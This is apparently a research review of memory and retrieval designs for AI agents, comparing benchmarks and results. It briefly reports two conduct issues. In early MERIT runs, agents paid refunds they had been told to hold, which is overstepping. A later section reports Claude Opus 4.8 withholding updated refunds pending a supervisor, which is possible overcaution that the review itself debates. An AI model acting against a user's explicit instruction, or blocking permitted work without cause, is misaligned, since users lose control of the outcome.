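| Model | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with embeddings | Searches, BM25 / embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23.2 / 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 25.9 / 24.0 |
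| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 11.2 / 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 10.4 / 8.7 |

GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when given all the evidence documents at once. Most of its errors in the table therefore came from failing to find the evidence rather than misunderstanding it.

When Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) cut the same documents into 2.8 million short passages in *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, embeddings lost their advantage. gpt-oss-20b now did best with BM25, at 57.2%. The researchers found that the original BM25 settings had not corrected properly for the length of whole documents. They also found that agents tend to search with keywords and quoted phrases, as people do in a web search engine, which suits BM25 because it matches words. When they turned those queries into ordinary questions, the embedding models did much better.

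Adding a small reranker to BM25 reduced gpt-oss-20b's searches and raised its accuracy to 68.9%, close to what GPT-5, a far larger model, had achieved with embeddings. A reranker that reasons before scoring each passage had no clear advantage because it often misinterpreted the keyword queries. Adding a reranker seems a safer choice for developers than switching between BM25 and embeddings, since which of those works better depends on how the software splits the text and how the agent words its searches.

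### Letting the agent search the files

*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent without a retriever. The agent searched the BrowseComp-Plus documents with terminal commands such as grep and read whichever lines it chose. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, its accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 69.0% for an agent using embeddings, and the total cost for all 830 questions fell from $1,440 to $1,016.

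The terminal agent did better than the embedding agent because it made better use of each document, not because it found more of the right ones. For instance, it would search inside a document for a name and use the surrounding lines to plan its next search. It answered 176 questions that the embedding agent missed, and for 142 of those the embedding agent had already come across at least one document containing the answer. In a test on 100 questions with a cheaper model, GPT-5.4 nano, the terminal agent found 28% of the answer documents and got 73% of the questions right, while the embedding agent found 57% and got 45% right. The terminal agent also made twice as many tool calls and cost 10 cents a question instead of 5. A version limited to grep and reading files scored 61% at less than 4 cents a question.

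But Li and colleagues changed more than the search method. The embedding agent with Sonnet used the benchmark's standard program, while the terminal agent ran in Claude Code and could open any part of a document. Chen and colleagues had found that letting GPT-4.1 open whole documents raised its accuracy from 35.4% to 43.6%, so some of the terminal agent's gain probably comes from access to the full text.

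File search also gets worse as the collection grows. When Li and colleagues doubled the collection to 200,000 documents, the agent needed 87 tool calls per question instead of 39, and its accuracy fell by 13.6 points. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was down to 37.5%.

### How a growing store affects accuracy

*BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect over a much wider range. It used 500 questions about the wiki pages, chats, tickets and emails of a fictional company. The smallest collection contained all the evidence and some documents chosen to mislead, such as ones with an outdated version of the right fact. Every larger collection kept those documents and added unrelated ones. The same model, Qwen3.6-27B, answered the questions with each search method. Answers were scored out of 100 for being both correct and complete.

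| Documents | BM25 | Agent searching files | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 74.7 | 77.4 | 58.1 |
| 6,980 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 51.0 |
| 42,587 | 61.2 | 58.9 | 40.7 |
| 131,876 | 55.2 | 50.9 | 36.0 |
| 511,959 | 50.5 | 30.7 | 29.9 |

BM25 lost a third of its score as unrelated material accumulated in the store and made the right item harder to find. The evidence never changed, and nothing in the store went out of date.

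The file-searching agent did best with the smallest collection, but it used 226,000 tokens per question, compared with 5,800 for BM25. BM25 overtook it when the collection reached about 10 million tokens. At 50 tokens a message, that is 200,000 messages, far more than one customer will send, but a busy shop that searches all its correspondence could have that many. With the full collection, the agent ran out of its 80 permitted model calls on 31% of questions, and its accuracy fell on the other questions too. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that a ranked search should narrow the collection before an agent explores it.

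Embeddings did badly here, but the embedding model had only 0.6 billion parameters. On BrowseComp-Plus, the 8-billion-parameter version put more than twice as much of the evidence in its top five results. Graph stores, by contrast, can take a lot of computation and time to build. One, HippoRAG 2, used 724 million tokens to process 131,876 documents and then scored 41.0, well below BM25. Another, LightRAG, would have taken an estimated four years to process the full collection on a single machine.

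### Grep on chat histories

An agent's history is mostly conversation, which is less tidy than company documents. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared grep with embeddings on 116 questions about long chat histories. It tested five models, each in a custom agent program called Chronos and in a coding agent from the model's maker. When the search results went straight into the context, grep scored higher in all ten combinations, by 2 to 23 percentage points.

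Their other results weaken the case for grep. When the tool saved its results to a file that the agent had to open, embedding search was more accurate than grep in five of the ten combinations. GPT-5.4's accuracy with grep in Codex fell from 93.1% to 55.2%, although the history and search method were the same. In a second experiment, which varied the amount of irrelevant conversation, embedding search was more accurate in five of nine combinations with the full history. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 76.7% with grep and the full history in the first experiment and 94.0% in the second, under what appear to be the same conditions. That difference is larger than most gaps between grep and embedding search. Chronos also starts each question with 15 results from an embedding search, so its grep runs probably relied partly on embeddings.

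Sen and colleagues think grep did well because the answers often depend on exact details, such as a date, a number or a stated preference. The agent can also try other words when a search fails. Grep is less suitable when the wording is unpredictable or the text is damaged. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) found that errors from converting PDFs to text made grep substantially worse, because garbled words no longer match the search. Training can help agents use grep. The agent trained in *GrepSeek* (2026) had the best results on five of eight question sets, with the largest advantage on those that needed several steps.

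The theoretical limit on how many combinations an embedding search can return does not explain any of these differences, because it applies to far larger sets of results. How a builder divides the text, words the queries and delivers the results matters at least as much as the kind of search.

### What the question-answering benchmarks contain

Developers usually test memory systems by loading a long history, asking questions about it and grading the answers. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compares the sizes of the main benchmarks, four of which are shown below. The history sizes are averages or ranges.

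| Benchmark | History | Tokens | What the questions test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | Chats between two people | 16,000 | Single facts, facts to combine, dates and order |
| LongMemEval | Chats between a user and an assistant | 115,000 to 1.5 million | Facts, preferences, changes, dates, unanswerable questions |
| MemoryAgentBench | Mixed documents and chats | 285,000 | Lookup, learning from examples, overall understanding, forgetting |
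| BEAM | Chats between a user and an assistant | 124,000 to 10 million | Recall and updating over very long conversations |

LoCoMo has only ten conversations. *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) reports that people wrote 1,986 questions about them, or about 199 per conversation. This is a small sample, because a system that misreads one conversation may get many of its questions wrong. LoCoMo's histories are also short enough to fit into any current context window many times over.

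In LongMemEval, each of the 500 questions has its own history of sessions, only a few of which contain the evidence. For a question about the customer's address, the evidence might be in the sessions of 2 March and 16 March, among 50 others about refunds, recipes and holidays. A language model grades each answer as right or wrong, following separate instructions for each type of question. For example, it accepts a count of days that is off by one, and when the history doesn't contain the answer, it grades the response as right only if the system declines to answer.

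MemoryAgentBench includes some LongMemEval questions and adds other tasks, such as sorting new items into categories learned from examples and summarising a long text. Its forgetting questions test whether a system drops facts that later ones have replaced. HaluMem checks separately for errors in extracting facts from a conversation, updating them, and using them to answer, so it can distinguish causes that a single score for the answer can't. If a shop's agent gives the wrong address, the first check could show that it saved the new address incorrectly, the second that it never replaced the old one, and the third that it had stored the right address but gave another.

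The grading method can change a score greatly. Some LoCoMo results use a language model as judge and others use F1, which here measures word overlap with the reference answer. Suppose the reference is "9 Harbour Street". The correct reply "She moved to 9 Harbour Street on 16 March" contains all three words but also six others, so its F1 is 0.50. The wrong reply "8 Harbour Street" scores 0.67. A judge would mark the first right and the second wrong, provided it compared the house numbers.

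### Why published scores disagree

The highest scores are now above 90%. *Agent Zero Memory* reports 95.6% on LongMemEval for its own system, just ahead of Mastra at 94.9%. On LoCoMo it reports 93.6% for its own system, 92.5% for Mem0 and 75.1% for Zep, which stores facts in a graph with dates. The LoCoMo figures cover 1,540 of the 1,986 questions in the full set.

Other publications give very different numbers for the same products. *TEM* (2026) lists Mem0's earlier LoCoMo result as 66.9%, with GPT-4o mini writing the answers and a language model judging them. *Remember Before You're Asked* ran its own tests of Mem0 and Zep, with GPT-4.1 writing the answers. Its LoCoMo scores were at most 34 for Mem0 and at most 9 for Zep. Different measures could explain part of the gap. But a system that scores almost perfectly in one publication and very low in another was probably also set up differently,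 since developers have little reason to spend as long tuning a competitor's system as their own.

Scores also depend on the model that reads the memories. Zep's reported score on LongMemEval was 63.8% with GPT-4o mini and 71.2% with GPT-4o. *Agent Zero Memory* compares its own 95.6% with Zep's 71.2%, which Zep got with a model released in 2024. It attributes the quality of its answers to its memory design, because eight models with that design scored within 3.4 points of one another. This shows that the design works with several models, but we can't tell from Zep's older score how Zep would do with any of them. On LoCoMo, *MemFit* (2026) found that moving from GPT-4.1 mini to Gemma 3 27B lowered its own system's score by about 5 points and its strongest rival's by 14.

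Comparisons are more informative when one team runs every system with the same model, though the team's own system still tends to win. *MemFit* made such a comparison on LongMemEval histories of about 115,000 tokens, using GPT-4o mini to write the answers.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| MemFit | 64.6% |
| LightMem | 64.3% |
| A-MEM | 62.6% |
| Plain retrieval | 61.0% |
| Full replay | 56.8% |
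| Mem0 | 53.6% |

Mem0 did worse than giving the model the whole history, and plain retrieval came within 4 points of the best system. With 500 questions, the 0.3-point difference between the top two systems is one or two answers.

Keyword search over plain text is also hard to beat on coding tasks. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) ran 29 memory systems on the same 150 tasks. An agent with ordinary text search in a database solved 75, and the best dedicated memory system solved 77. Each system had only one run, so the difference of two tasks could easily be chance. Full replay, plain retrieval and text search are therefore worth trying before anything more elaborate, and worth testing with the model the agent will use.

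### LongMemEval-V2: remembering how a workplace works

The histories in those chat benchmarks are about a person. An agent that does office work also needs to know its tools, such as where a website hides a setting or which button fails without warning. Wu and colleagues wrote 451 questions to test whether a memory system can acquire this kind of experience. Their histories are records of an agent working in a web shop, the shop's administration pages, a forum and ServiceNow, a program that companies use to manage internal requests. Each record, or trajectory, contains the screens the agent saw and the actions it took on one task. About half of the agent's attempts failed, and many questions can be answered only from the failed ones.

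The questions cover five abilities:

- recalling what a page looked like and what it offered
- predicting how an action changes the site
- knowing the steps of a common task
- knowing the site's recurring problems, which the researchers call gotchas
- noticing when a question assumes something that isn't true of this site

The researchers kept only questions that at least two of four leading models got wrong without the history. The small version has 100 trajectories, or about 25 million tokens, and the medium version has about 500 trajectories and 115 million tokens. Both are too long to replay in full. The memory system reads the trajectories in order, then receives a question and returns at most 200,000 tokens of evidence. Qwen3.5-9B answers from that evidence. Because every memory system is tested with this same model, differences in accuracy come from the evidence the systems return.

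| Memory system | Accuracy, small | Accuracy, medium | Seconds per query, small / medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0 / 0 |
| Embedding search of screens | 42.8% | 38.1% | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| The same, plus written notes | 51.0% | 45.9% | 0.2 / 0.3 |
| AgentRunbook-R | 58.6% | 57.0% | 27 / 26 |
| Codex searching files | 69.9% | 68.7% | 177 / 186 |
| AgentRunbook-C | 74.9% | 70.1% | 108 / 140 |

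The researchers built both AgentRunbook systems. AgentRunbook-R keeps three separate collections: the original screens, descriptions of what each action changed, and general notes on procedures and pitfalls. A model selects which collections to search and writes the queries. AgentRunbook-C saves the trajectories as files and has Codex search them using written instructions, an overview of the files and a script for common searches.

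Codex did well without any of those aids, so the files and a capable agent account for most of the result. But the comparison favours the coding agents, because they ran on GPT-5.4 mini at its highest reasoning setting, while AgentRunbook-R used the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B to plan its searches. The coding agents were also slow, taking two or three minutes, which may be acceptable before a long piece of office work but not while a customer is waiting for a reply.

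Removing one collection at a time shows what each contributes to AgentRunbook-R. Without the original screens, its accuracy on the small version fell from 58.6% to 42.3%, and on questions about what pages contain it fell from 66.1% to 28.6%. Without the general notes, overall accuracy fell by less than a percentage point on the small version but by 7 points on the medium one. The notes became more useful as the history grew, but they couldn't replace the original screens.

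The hardest questions were gotchas, in which an inexperienced colleague who is stuck sends the agent a message and a screenshot. On the small version, AgentRunbook-C answered 48% of them correctly, while Codex alone answered 59%. Even when the researchers gave Codex only the trajectories that contained the answers, it got 52% of the gotchas right, compared with 90% of all questions that had an answer. The agent has to recognise the problem before it can look up the remedy, and a better store alone doesn't help it do that.

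### How much of a user's life is left in the store

Most benchmarks grade answers, so they test what is in an agent's memory only indirectly. *MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines the stored memory itself. The researchers created 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden facts about their skills, knowledge, past events, character and preferences for how an assistant should help. For example, a user who is cautious about money asks for help with paying off a loan early, and their replies reveal the caution without stating it. The researchers rejected any task whose wording gave the hidden fact away.

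After all 31 tasks, a model tried to reconstruct each fact from the agent's memory, first from the entire store and then from the five items that the system's search returned. A judge scored each reconstruction from 0 to 1. The final scores give the five kinds of fact equal weight.

| Memory system | Characters stored per user | Recovery from full store | Recovery from top five |
|---|---|---|---|
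| Mem0 | 42,000 | 0.613 | 0.473 |
| A-MEM | 47,000 | 0.611 | 0.540 |
| Every message, word for word | 106,000 | 0.624 | 0.503 |
| Mem-T | 478,000 | 0.130 | 0.465 |

All four systems completed at least 99.8% of the tasks, but so did an agent without memory, which failed only one task in 1,550. Each task was a self-contained request that a competent assistant could handle without knowing the user. Completion rates on such tasks can't show whether memory makes a difference to an agent's work.

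Larger stores did little to improve what an agent could recover. Keeping every message took more than twice the space of A-MEM, which writes linked notes and revises them, but improved recovery from the full store by only 0.013 and lowered recovery from the top five. Mem-T, in which a specially trained model manages the store, kept ten times as much as A-MEM without improving recovery. It scored 0.130 on the full store, which was too large for the reader's context window. Well-organised notes can therefore be both smaller and easier to search than a transcript, at least over 31 short tasks.

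The transcript scored only 0.624, even though that store had lost nothing. The researchers judged that the users had revealed enough about nearly all the facts, so the reader must often have failed to infer a trait from scattered remarks. But when people checked 30 of the failures attributed to memory, they confirmed that the user had revealed the fact in only 22, so the stores may perform somewhat better than their scores suggest.

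The gap between the last two columns is a clearer sign of poor retrievability. From the transcript, the reader recovered 982 of the 1,550 facts when it could see everything and 682 when it saw only five items. The search used one fixed query for each kind of fact, and an agent that rewrote its queries might find more. Past events were affected most. With A-MEM, recovery from the top five items was 0.72 for preferences and 0.35 for events. People repeat preferences such as "keep it short", but they usually mention an event once, and the system has to preserve both the event and its consequences.

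Ma and colleagues then had a model answer questions in each user's character, using five retrieved memories. Each of the three memory systems tested raised the overall score from 3.88 to at least 4.10 out of 5. Systems with higher recovery scored higher, but by no more than 0.03.

### From recalling a fact to acting on it

A recall question makes it clear that the agent needs a memory, and usually which one. "Where does the customer live now?" is an easier prompt than "Please send another box of filters", which doesn't mention an address. An agent could answer the question correctly but, when the order arrives, use the address on the customer's last invoice without searching its memory. LongMemEval-V2's gotchas are closer to real work because the agent has to identify the problem from a screenshot, but the test ends with the agent's answer and doesn't check whether the advice works.

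Recall scores also weight all mistakes equally, so forgetting a customer's nut allergy counts the same as forgetting her favourite roast. An agent that recalls a fact correctly may still over-generalise from it when it acts.

Few published results show how well recall predicts performance. *Harness the Memory* (2026) examined 52 papers that tested a memory system on a memory benchmark. LoCoMo and LongMemEval accounted for 62% of the benchmark results. None of the papers also measured how well an agent with the system carried out tasks, so they can't be used to compare a system's recall with its effect on an agent's work. The survey left out systems that developers had tested only on tasks, so it doesn't show that such tests are rare.

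Memory systems with good recall can still protect users' data poorly. For example, a shop's agent that readily recalls a customer's new address might also endanger her by giving it to her former partner. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) tested several memory systems on recall, privacy, security and users' control over their data. No system led on every performance benchmark, and some with strong performance scores did poorly on privacy, security and user control. Rules that restricted what the system could return reduced inappropriate disclosures but also made the agent less helpful.

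To find out whether memory improves an agent's actions, researchers need tasks that the agent can't do well without memory. In MemoryArena, later tasks depend on what happened in earlier sessions. Du reports that agents with an active memory completed more than 80% of the tasks, while those that relied on a long context alone completed about 45%.

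## Experiments that swap the memory of an agent doing tasks

Researchers can test whether memory changes what an agent does by giving it the same tasks and changing only its memory. Mishra and Mishra (2026) did this in *When Does Memory Help?* with a benchmark called MERIT. Each task ends in an action, such as a refund or a change to a server's settings, and software checks whether the action was right.

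### How MERIT works

In each episode, an agent talks to a simulated user and has tools for reading and changing a small database. Four to six episodes about the same people or systems form an arc, with four kinds of episode:

- A plant episode establishes a fact, and the user tells the agent not to act on it yet.
- An update episode changes the fact.
- A probe episode asks for something that depends on the fact without stating it.
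- An independent episode contains everything the agent needs.

The coffee customer's messages have almost the same form. She gives an address on 2 March and updates it on 16 March, and her order on 23 March tests the agent's memory of it.

In customer support, the facts are refund amounts and addresses. In IT operations, they are software versions that are safe to go back to and fixes for faulty settings. For a personal assistant, they include preferred meeting rooms and dinner plans. Easy probes need one fact, medium probes need several, and hard probes need the latest value of a fact that has changed.

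A leak check confirms that the needed value appears neither in the probe's text nor in the starting database. In early runs, some agents paid refunds during the plant episode despite the instruction to wait, and the later probe then counted as a success because the refund was already in the database. Mishra and Mishra therefore changed MERIT to give credit only if the database goes from wrong to right during the probe.

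The six memory conditions are no memory, full replay of earlier transcripts, embedding search, a summary that a language model rewrites after every episode, a structured fact store with update-on-write, and a combination of the fact store and embedding search. Mishra and Mishra built their own version of each, because a commercial product's score also reflects its tuning and prompts. Everything else in the agent's prompt stayed the same.

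The pilot had 9,940 episodes, all with gpt-4.1-mini. The main experiment had 13,500 episodes across gpt-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In the main experiment, gpt-4.1-mini always did the summarising and fact extraction, so only the acting model varied. The 23,440 episodes cost $42.57 in total.

### What happened when facts changed

Without memory, the agent in the pilot completed none of the tasks that depended on an earlier fact, although it completed at least 83% of the independent tasks. On easy tasks, every kind of memory raised the success rate by at least 55 percentage points.

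The designs differed most on tasks involving updated facts. The table shows the percentage of these tasks completed in the main experiment for customer support, IT operations and personal assistant, in that order.

| Memory | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | gpt-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 90 / 95 / 30 | 70 / 45 / 60 | 70 / 38 / 37 |
| Summary | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 90 / 100 | 98 / 80 / 100 |
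| Fact store | 100 / 100 / 70 | 100 / 100 / 90 | 93 / 90 / 90 |
| Full replay | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

Scores with embedding search ranged from 30% to 95%, and every model did badly with it in at least one domain. The scores also depended on which tasks the software generated. With gpt-4.1-mini in customer support, the same system scored 45%, 90% and 75% on tasks generated from three random seeds.

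The search often returned the old and new values together, with nothing to show which was newer. The agent then asked the user, chose the old value, or averaged the two. A fact store avoids this by replacing the old value when a new one arrives. The summary had a similar effect, because the model tended to keep only the latest value when it rewrote the text.

Full replay also contains both values, but in order, and all three models handled it perfectly, so they can evidently choose the current value when they can see the sequence. Much of the search's failure may therefore come from how it presents its results, and dating each result might fix a good part of the problem. Mishra and Mishra suggest marking how recent each memory is, but they didn't test this.

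In the pilot, the agent completed between 50% and 80% of the updated-fact tasks with the hybrid, compared with 75% to 100% with the fact store alone, because the hybrid's search brought back old values that the fact store had removed. Hybrids could still be useful for other tasks, since search and the fact store can each supply facts that the other misses. On IT tasks with several unchanged facts, the agent completed 95% with search and only 40% with the fact store.

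*When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) found the same weakness in agents that make payments and send messages. After details such as phone numbers were changed without telling the agent, an agent with retrieval memory acted on the wrong target in 143 episodes, 16.8% of those that called for an action. Some of these errors were payments to outdated recipients. The agent had made no such mistakes before the changes.

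### Having the right value and acting on it

In the pilot's updated-fact tasks, the search returned the latest value to the agent 55 times, and the agent acted on it in 30 of those cases. The published scores are all multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 such tasks per domain, or 60 in total. If so, the search found the right value in 92% of the tasks, but the agent completed only half of the tasks.

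The "weakest-gate" idea from *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* applies here. A search that never missed the current value would raise success only from 50% to about 55%. If the agent instead used 90% of the current values it received, success would exceed 80%. When embeddings replaced an earlier keyword search, the share of correct values the agent failed to use fell only from 53% to 45%.

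Mishra and Mishra call this share the "ignore rate", which is a little misleading when an outdated value is next to the right one, because the agent may have read both and chosen the wrong one. Their software also looks for the exact value in the agent's tool calls, so it misses some values that the agent reformatted. A person who checked 100 episodes agreed with the software on 93 and found that the agent had used the value in the other seven, so the true rate is probably somewhat below 45%.

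Agents also failed to use facts that nothing contradicted. With full replay, the agent in the pilot completed only 60% of the customer-support tasks that needed several facts, although the transcript contained all of them. It tended to act on the facts worded most like the request and overlook the others.

### What changing the extractor did

Mishra and Mishra ran the pilot twice, first with simple versions of the memory designs and then with better ones. With the simple summary, which just cut the text to fit, the agent completed 0%, 15% and 0% of the updated-fact tasks in the three domains. With a summary written by a language model, it completed 100%, 70% and 100%.

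The fact store got worse in one domain, IT. Its first version recognised facts with hand-written patterns and completed every IT task that needed several facts. A later version used a language model to extract the facts, but it missed some that the patterns had caught, and success on these tasks fell to 40%.

The language model also saved bad records that the patterns had rejected. When Mishra and Mishra added outdated records to customer support at a rate of 30%, the fact store lost 20 percentage points and the hybrid lost 25, compared with at most 5 for the version with patterns. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, the hybrid's loss was statistically significant but the fact store's wasn't.

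Extraction quality varied by subject and mattered as much as the choice of design. A builder who picks a fact store from the results table therefore can't expect to get the same scores.

### What the memory cost

Mishra and Mishra measured value for money as

(success with memory − success without) / (cost with memory − cost without).

On easy customer-support tasks, an episode cost 0.046 cents without memory, 0.066 cents with the fact store and 0.126 cents with full replay. These costs include the calls that write and search the memory. Depending on the domain, the best design gave 2.7 to 3.9 times as much value for money as full replay. The best design was embedding search for IT operations and the fact store for the other two domains.

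These ratios make full replay look worse than it would be for most businesses. It costs 0.06 cents more per episode than the fact store, or 6 cents more per hundred episodes. If it gets five more of those hundred tasks right, each extra success costs about 1.2 cents, far less than sending a parcel to the wrong house.

But the histories in MERIT are short, and an episode with full replay uses only about 2,900 tokens. In *Beyond the Context Window*, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026) found that when the history is 100,000 tokens long, a memory of extracted facts becomes cheaper after about ten turns of conversation than re-reading the full history.

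### A model that remembered and declined

Mishra and Mishra also tried Claude Opus 4.8 on the updated customer-support tasks. With full replay it completed 75% of them, while the three models in the main experiment had completed them all. In the transcripts, Opus quoted the correct refund amount, so it had not forgotten it, but it declined to pay without confirmation from a supervisor because the only evidence for the new amount was its own earlier messages repeating what the user had said.

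A customer who talks an agent into a larger refund over several sessions looks a lot like a fraudster, so the agent may be right to be cautious. Ding and colleagues found that few researchers study this problem of authority. MERIT counts these cases as failures, so Mishra and Mishra recommend comparing each model's scores with its own score under full replay, which separates this kind of caution from memory failure.

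Claude Sonnet 5 did not hesitate in the same way. It completed all tasks with full replay, the summary or the fact store, 90% of tasks with the hybrid, and 75% with embedding search. The weakness of undated search results has now appeared in four models and is the best-supported finding in the study.

The exact percentages are less certain. With 20 tasks in a cell, a measured score of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 70%. The users follow scripts, all three domains are artificial, and each design has only one serious implementation. The arcs are also so short that the summary went through only a handful of rewrites, so there is little evidence of how well it would work after hundreds.

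### MemoryArena: when the tasks themselves are hard

Once a MERIT agent knows the right address or amount, the rest of the task is easy. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested memory on harder tasks. Each of its 701 tasks has about seven subtasks, and the agent does each subtask in a new session. In one shopping task, the agent buys a television, then a compact soundbar, then a wall mount that must suit both. In other tasks, the agent adds travellers to a group trip, narrows down a web search one condition at a time, or proves the steps of a result from a research paper.

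The table shows the percentage of whole tasks that agents running GPT-5-mini completed with some of the memory systems. No system completed a group trip.

| Memory | Shopping | Web search | Maths | Physics | Average, including travel | Seconds per subtask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay | 1 | 6 | 21 | 50 | 16 | 74 |
| BM25 | 0 | 28 | 18 | 40 | 17 | 107 |
| Embedding search | 0 | 23 | 25 | 50 | 20 | 107 |
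| Mem0 | 0 | 24 | 18 | 25 | 13 | 115 |
| Letta | 0 | 16 | 11 | 45 | 14 | 133 |

These results are far below the success rates that Du reports for the same benchmark. The measurements that He and colleagues made themselves are the better source, and they show no system averaging more than 20%.

The scores are low partly because one mistake fails the whole task. With full replay, the agent made 58% of the purchases correctly. If it had a 58% chance of getting each of six purchases right, it would complete only about 4% of the shopping tasks. The averages give 20 physics tasks the same weight as 270 group trips, so small differences between systems mean little.

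Memory clearly helped with web search, where the record of a task was longest, at about 122,000 tokens. In the other four kinds of task, it brought little or no gain over full replay. Averaged across all five, every memory system was slower than full replay, though a few were faster on particular kinds. When He and colleagues repeated part of the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores rose a little but the pattern was the same.

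MemoryArena also gave agents a nearly ideal memory, with the correct results of all earlier subtasks and a short account of how to reach them. Success rose by 16 percentage points in maths and by no more than 5 in shopping, travel and web search. Agents still failed most tasks, so forgetting was not the main obstacle. This supports MERIT's finding that having the right information is not enough, although the reasons differ. MERIT's agents often had to choose between two values, while MemoryArena's had to satisfy many conditions at once.

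In MemoryArena, plain search did at least as well on average as systems that extract or reorganise information, such as Mem0 and Letta, but in MERIT it was the weakest design on updated facts. Differences between the tasks explain much of this. A MemoryArena agent mostly needs exact details that are still true, such as the size of the soundbar, and a system that condenses the record can lose them. MERIT's hard tasks require the agent to discard a detail that is no longer true. Search often did well in MERIT too when the facts didn't change.

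Search can also miss a detail the agent needs. In one shopping task, BM25 returned the rules about which mounts suit which soundbars but not the record that the agent had bought a compact soundbar, and the agent chose an incompatible mount. With full replay, it chose correctly.

### Reusing lessons from earlier tasks

An agent can also store what it has learned about how to do tasks, as in *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025). After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded and writes at most three short lessons, including lessons from failures. Before the next task, the agent receives the lessons from the most similar earlier task. For example, an agent without memory looked for a customer's first purchase in a list of recent orders and gave the wrong date. With a relevant lesson, it opened the full order history.

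Across 684 tasks on simulated websites, ReasoningBank raised three models' success rates by 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, went from 40.5% to 48.8%. On a set of real software bugs, the two Gemini models gained 4.6 and 3.4 points. These gains are much smaller than MERIT's because the agent could already do many of the tasks without memory.

Total tokens per task rose by only 4.3%, because writing and judging the lessons took more tokens than the agent saved by finishing in fewer steps. Two other memories used 15% to 17% more tokens than no memory and helped less. One stored whole records of past attempts, and the other stored routines from successful ones. All three used the same search, so the difference came from what they stored, which is consistent with MERIT's results on extraction.

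On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with the lessons from one earlier task (49.7%) than with the lessons from four (44.4%). Without memory, it succeeded 39.0% of the time.

*Harness the Memory* found a similar pattern when it changed only the memory of agents doing household chores in a text-based simulation. A memory of distilled strategies, based on ReasoningBank, did best with Qwen3-32B, which completed 32.1% of the chores, compared with 22.4% without memory. With two other models the gain was less than 2 percentage points, and even the larger gain could be partly chance. Retrieving five strategies instead of one lowered the success rate by about 7 points, whereas retrieving more text improved answers to questions about past conversations.

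A good recall score didn't predict a good score on the chores either. With the same model, an agent using a graph store answered questions about past conversations best but completed only 23.1% of the chores. This is probably because the retrieved text contains the answer to a recall question, while an agent doing a chore mostly needs to attend to its current situation.

General lessons are a poor substitute for the specific facts of earlier tasks. In MemoryArena, agents using ReasoningBank completed 12% of tasks on average and made 27% of purchases correctly, compared with 16% and 58% for agents using full replay. Under ReasoningBank's instructions, the model writes general advice and leaves out the specifics of each task. Advice to check compatibility may be sound, but to follow it the agent also needs to know which soundbar it bought.

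*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared these uses of memory directly by running the same agents with and without saved experience. For four of the models tested, memory raised scores by 0.23 to 0.33 out of 1 on remembered facts and by 0.12 to 0.36 on updated ones. On tasks that reuse a procedure, the gain was only 0.03 to 0.12. These results are consistent with MERIT's finding that memory helps most when a task depends on information the agent can't get any other way.

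The differences between lesson memories can be small. *Causal Episodic Memory for Feedback-Driven Agent Repair* (2026) tested a system for correcting database queries, also called MERIT but unrelated to Mishra and Mishra's benchmark. Reusing past corrections helped on one set of questions, but the system's structured memory only tied with a simpler search there. On another set, a method in which the agent reflects on its mistakes beat MERIT by 2.8 points.

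### Agents that follow their past too closely

An agent that stores its own past answers as examples also stores its mistakes. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* with three agents, one that answered questions about medical records, one that planned a car's path and one that identified attacks on a network. The more closely a new request resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's answer resembled the stored answer, an effect they call "experience-following".

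Each agent started with 100 or 180 examples. The researchers then changed the rule for saving new ones and measured success over the whole run.

| What the agent saves | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every answer | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Answers a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Answers checked against the correct one | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

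Agents performed worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing new, and the difference was clear for two of them. A saved wrong answer served as an example for similar requests, so the agent copied it and saved the copy too.

Some stored answers were of little use even though the requests were similar. Deleting examples that had repeatedly led to poor results, along with those the agent rarely retrieved, cut the medical agent's store from 1,012 records to 248 and raised its success rate to 42.9%. That deletion relied on the correct answers, a stand-in for an error-free human reviewer. When a language model rated the examples instead, deleting those it rated poor lowered the network agent's success rate from 60.7% to 53.1%.

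Xiong and colleagues measured resource use by the number of stored records. Storing fewer records saves space but not many tokens, because each agent reads one to four examples per request regardless of the store's size. The checking also takes resources, especially if people do it.

Experience-following could help explain why agents in MERIT often failed to use a correct value. If a customer has given two addresses in similar messages, an agent that follows whatever resembles the current request has no basis for choosing the newer one.

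The results are harder to reconcile with ReasoningBank, which worked well although its judge assessed only 73% of attempts correctly. Raising the judge's accuracy to 90% in a simulation made little difference. ReasoningBank stores advice and instructs the agent to consider whether each lesson applies before acting. Xiong and colleagues' agents instead received complete past answers to imitate, which may have made mistakes easier to copy, though neither study tested this explanation.

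## Experiments on summarising and rewriting memory many times

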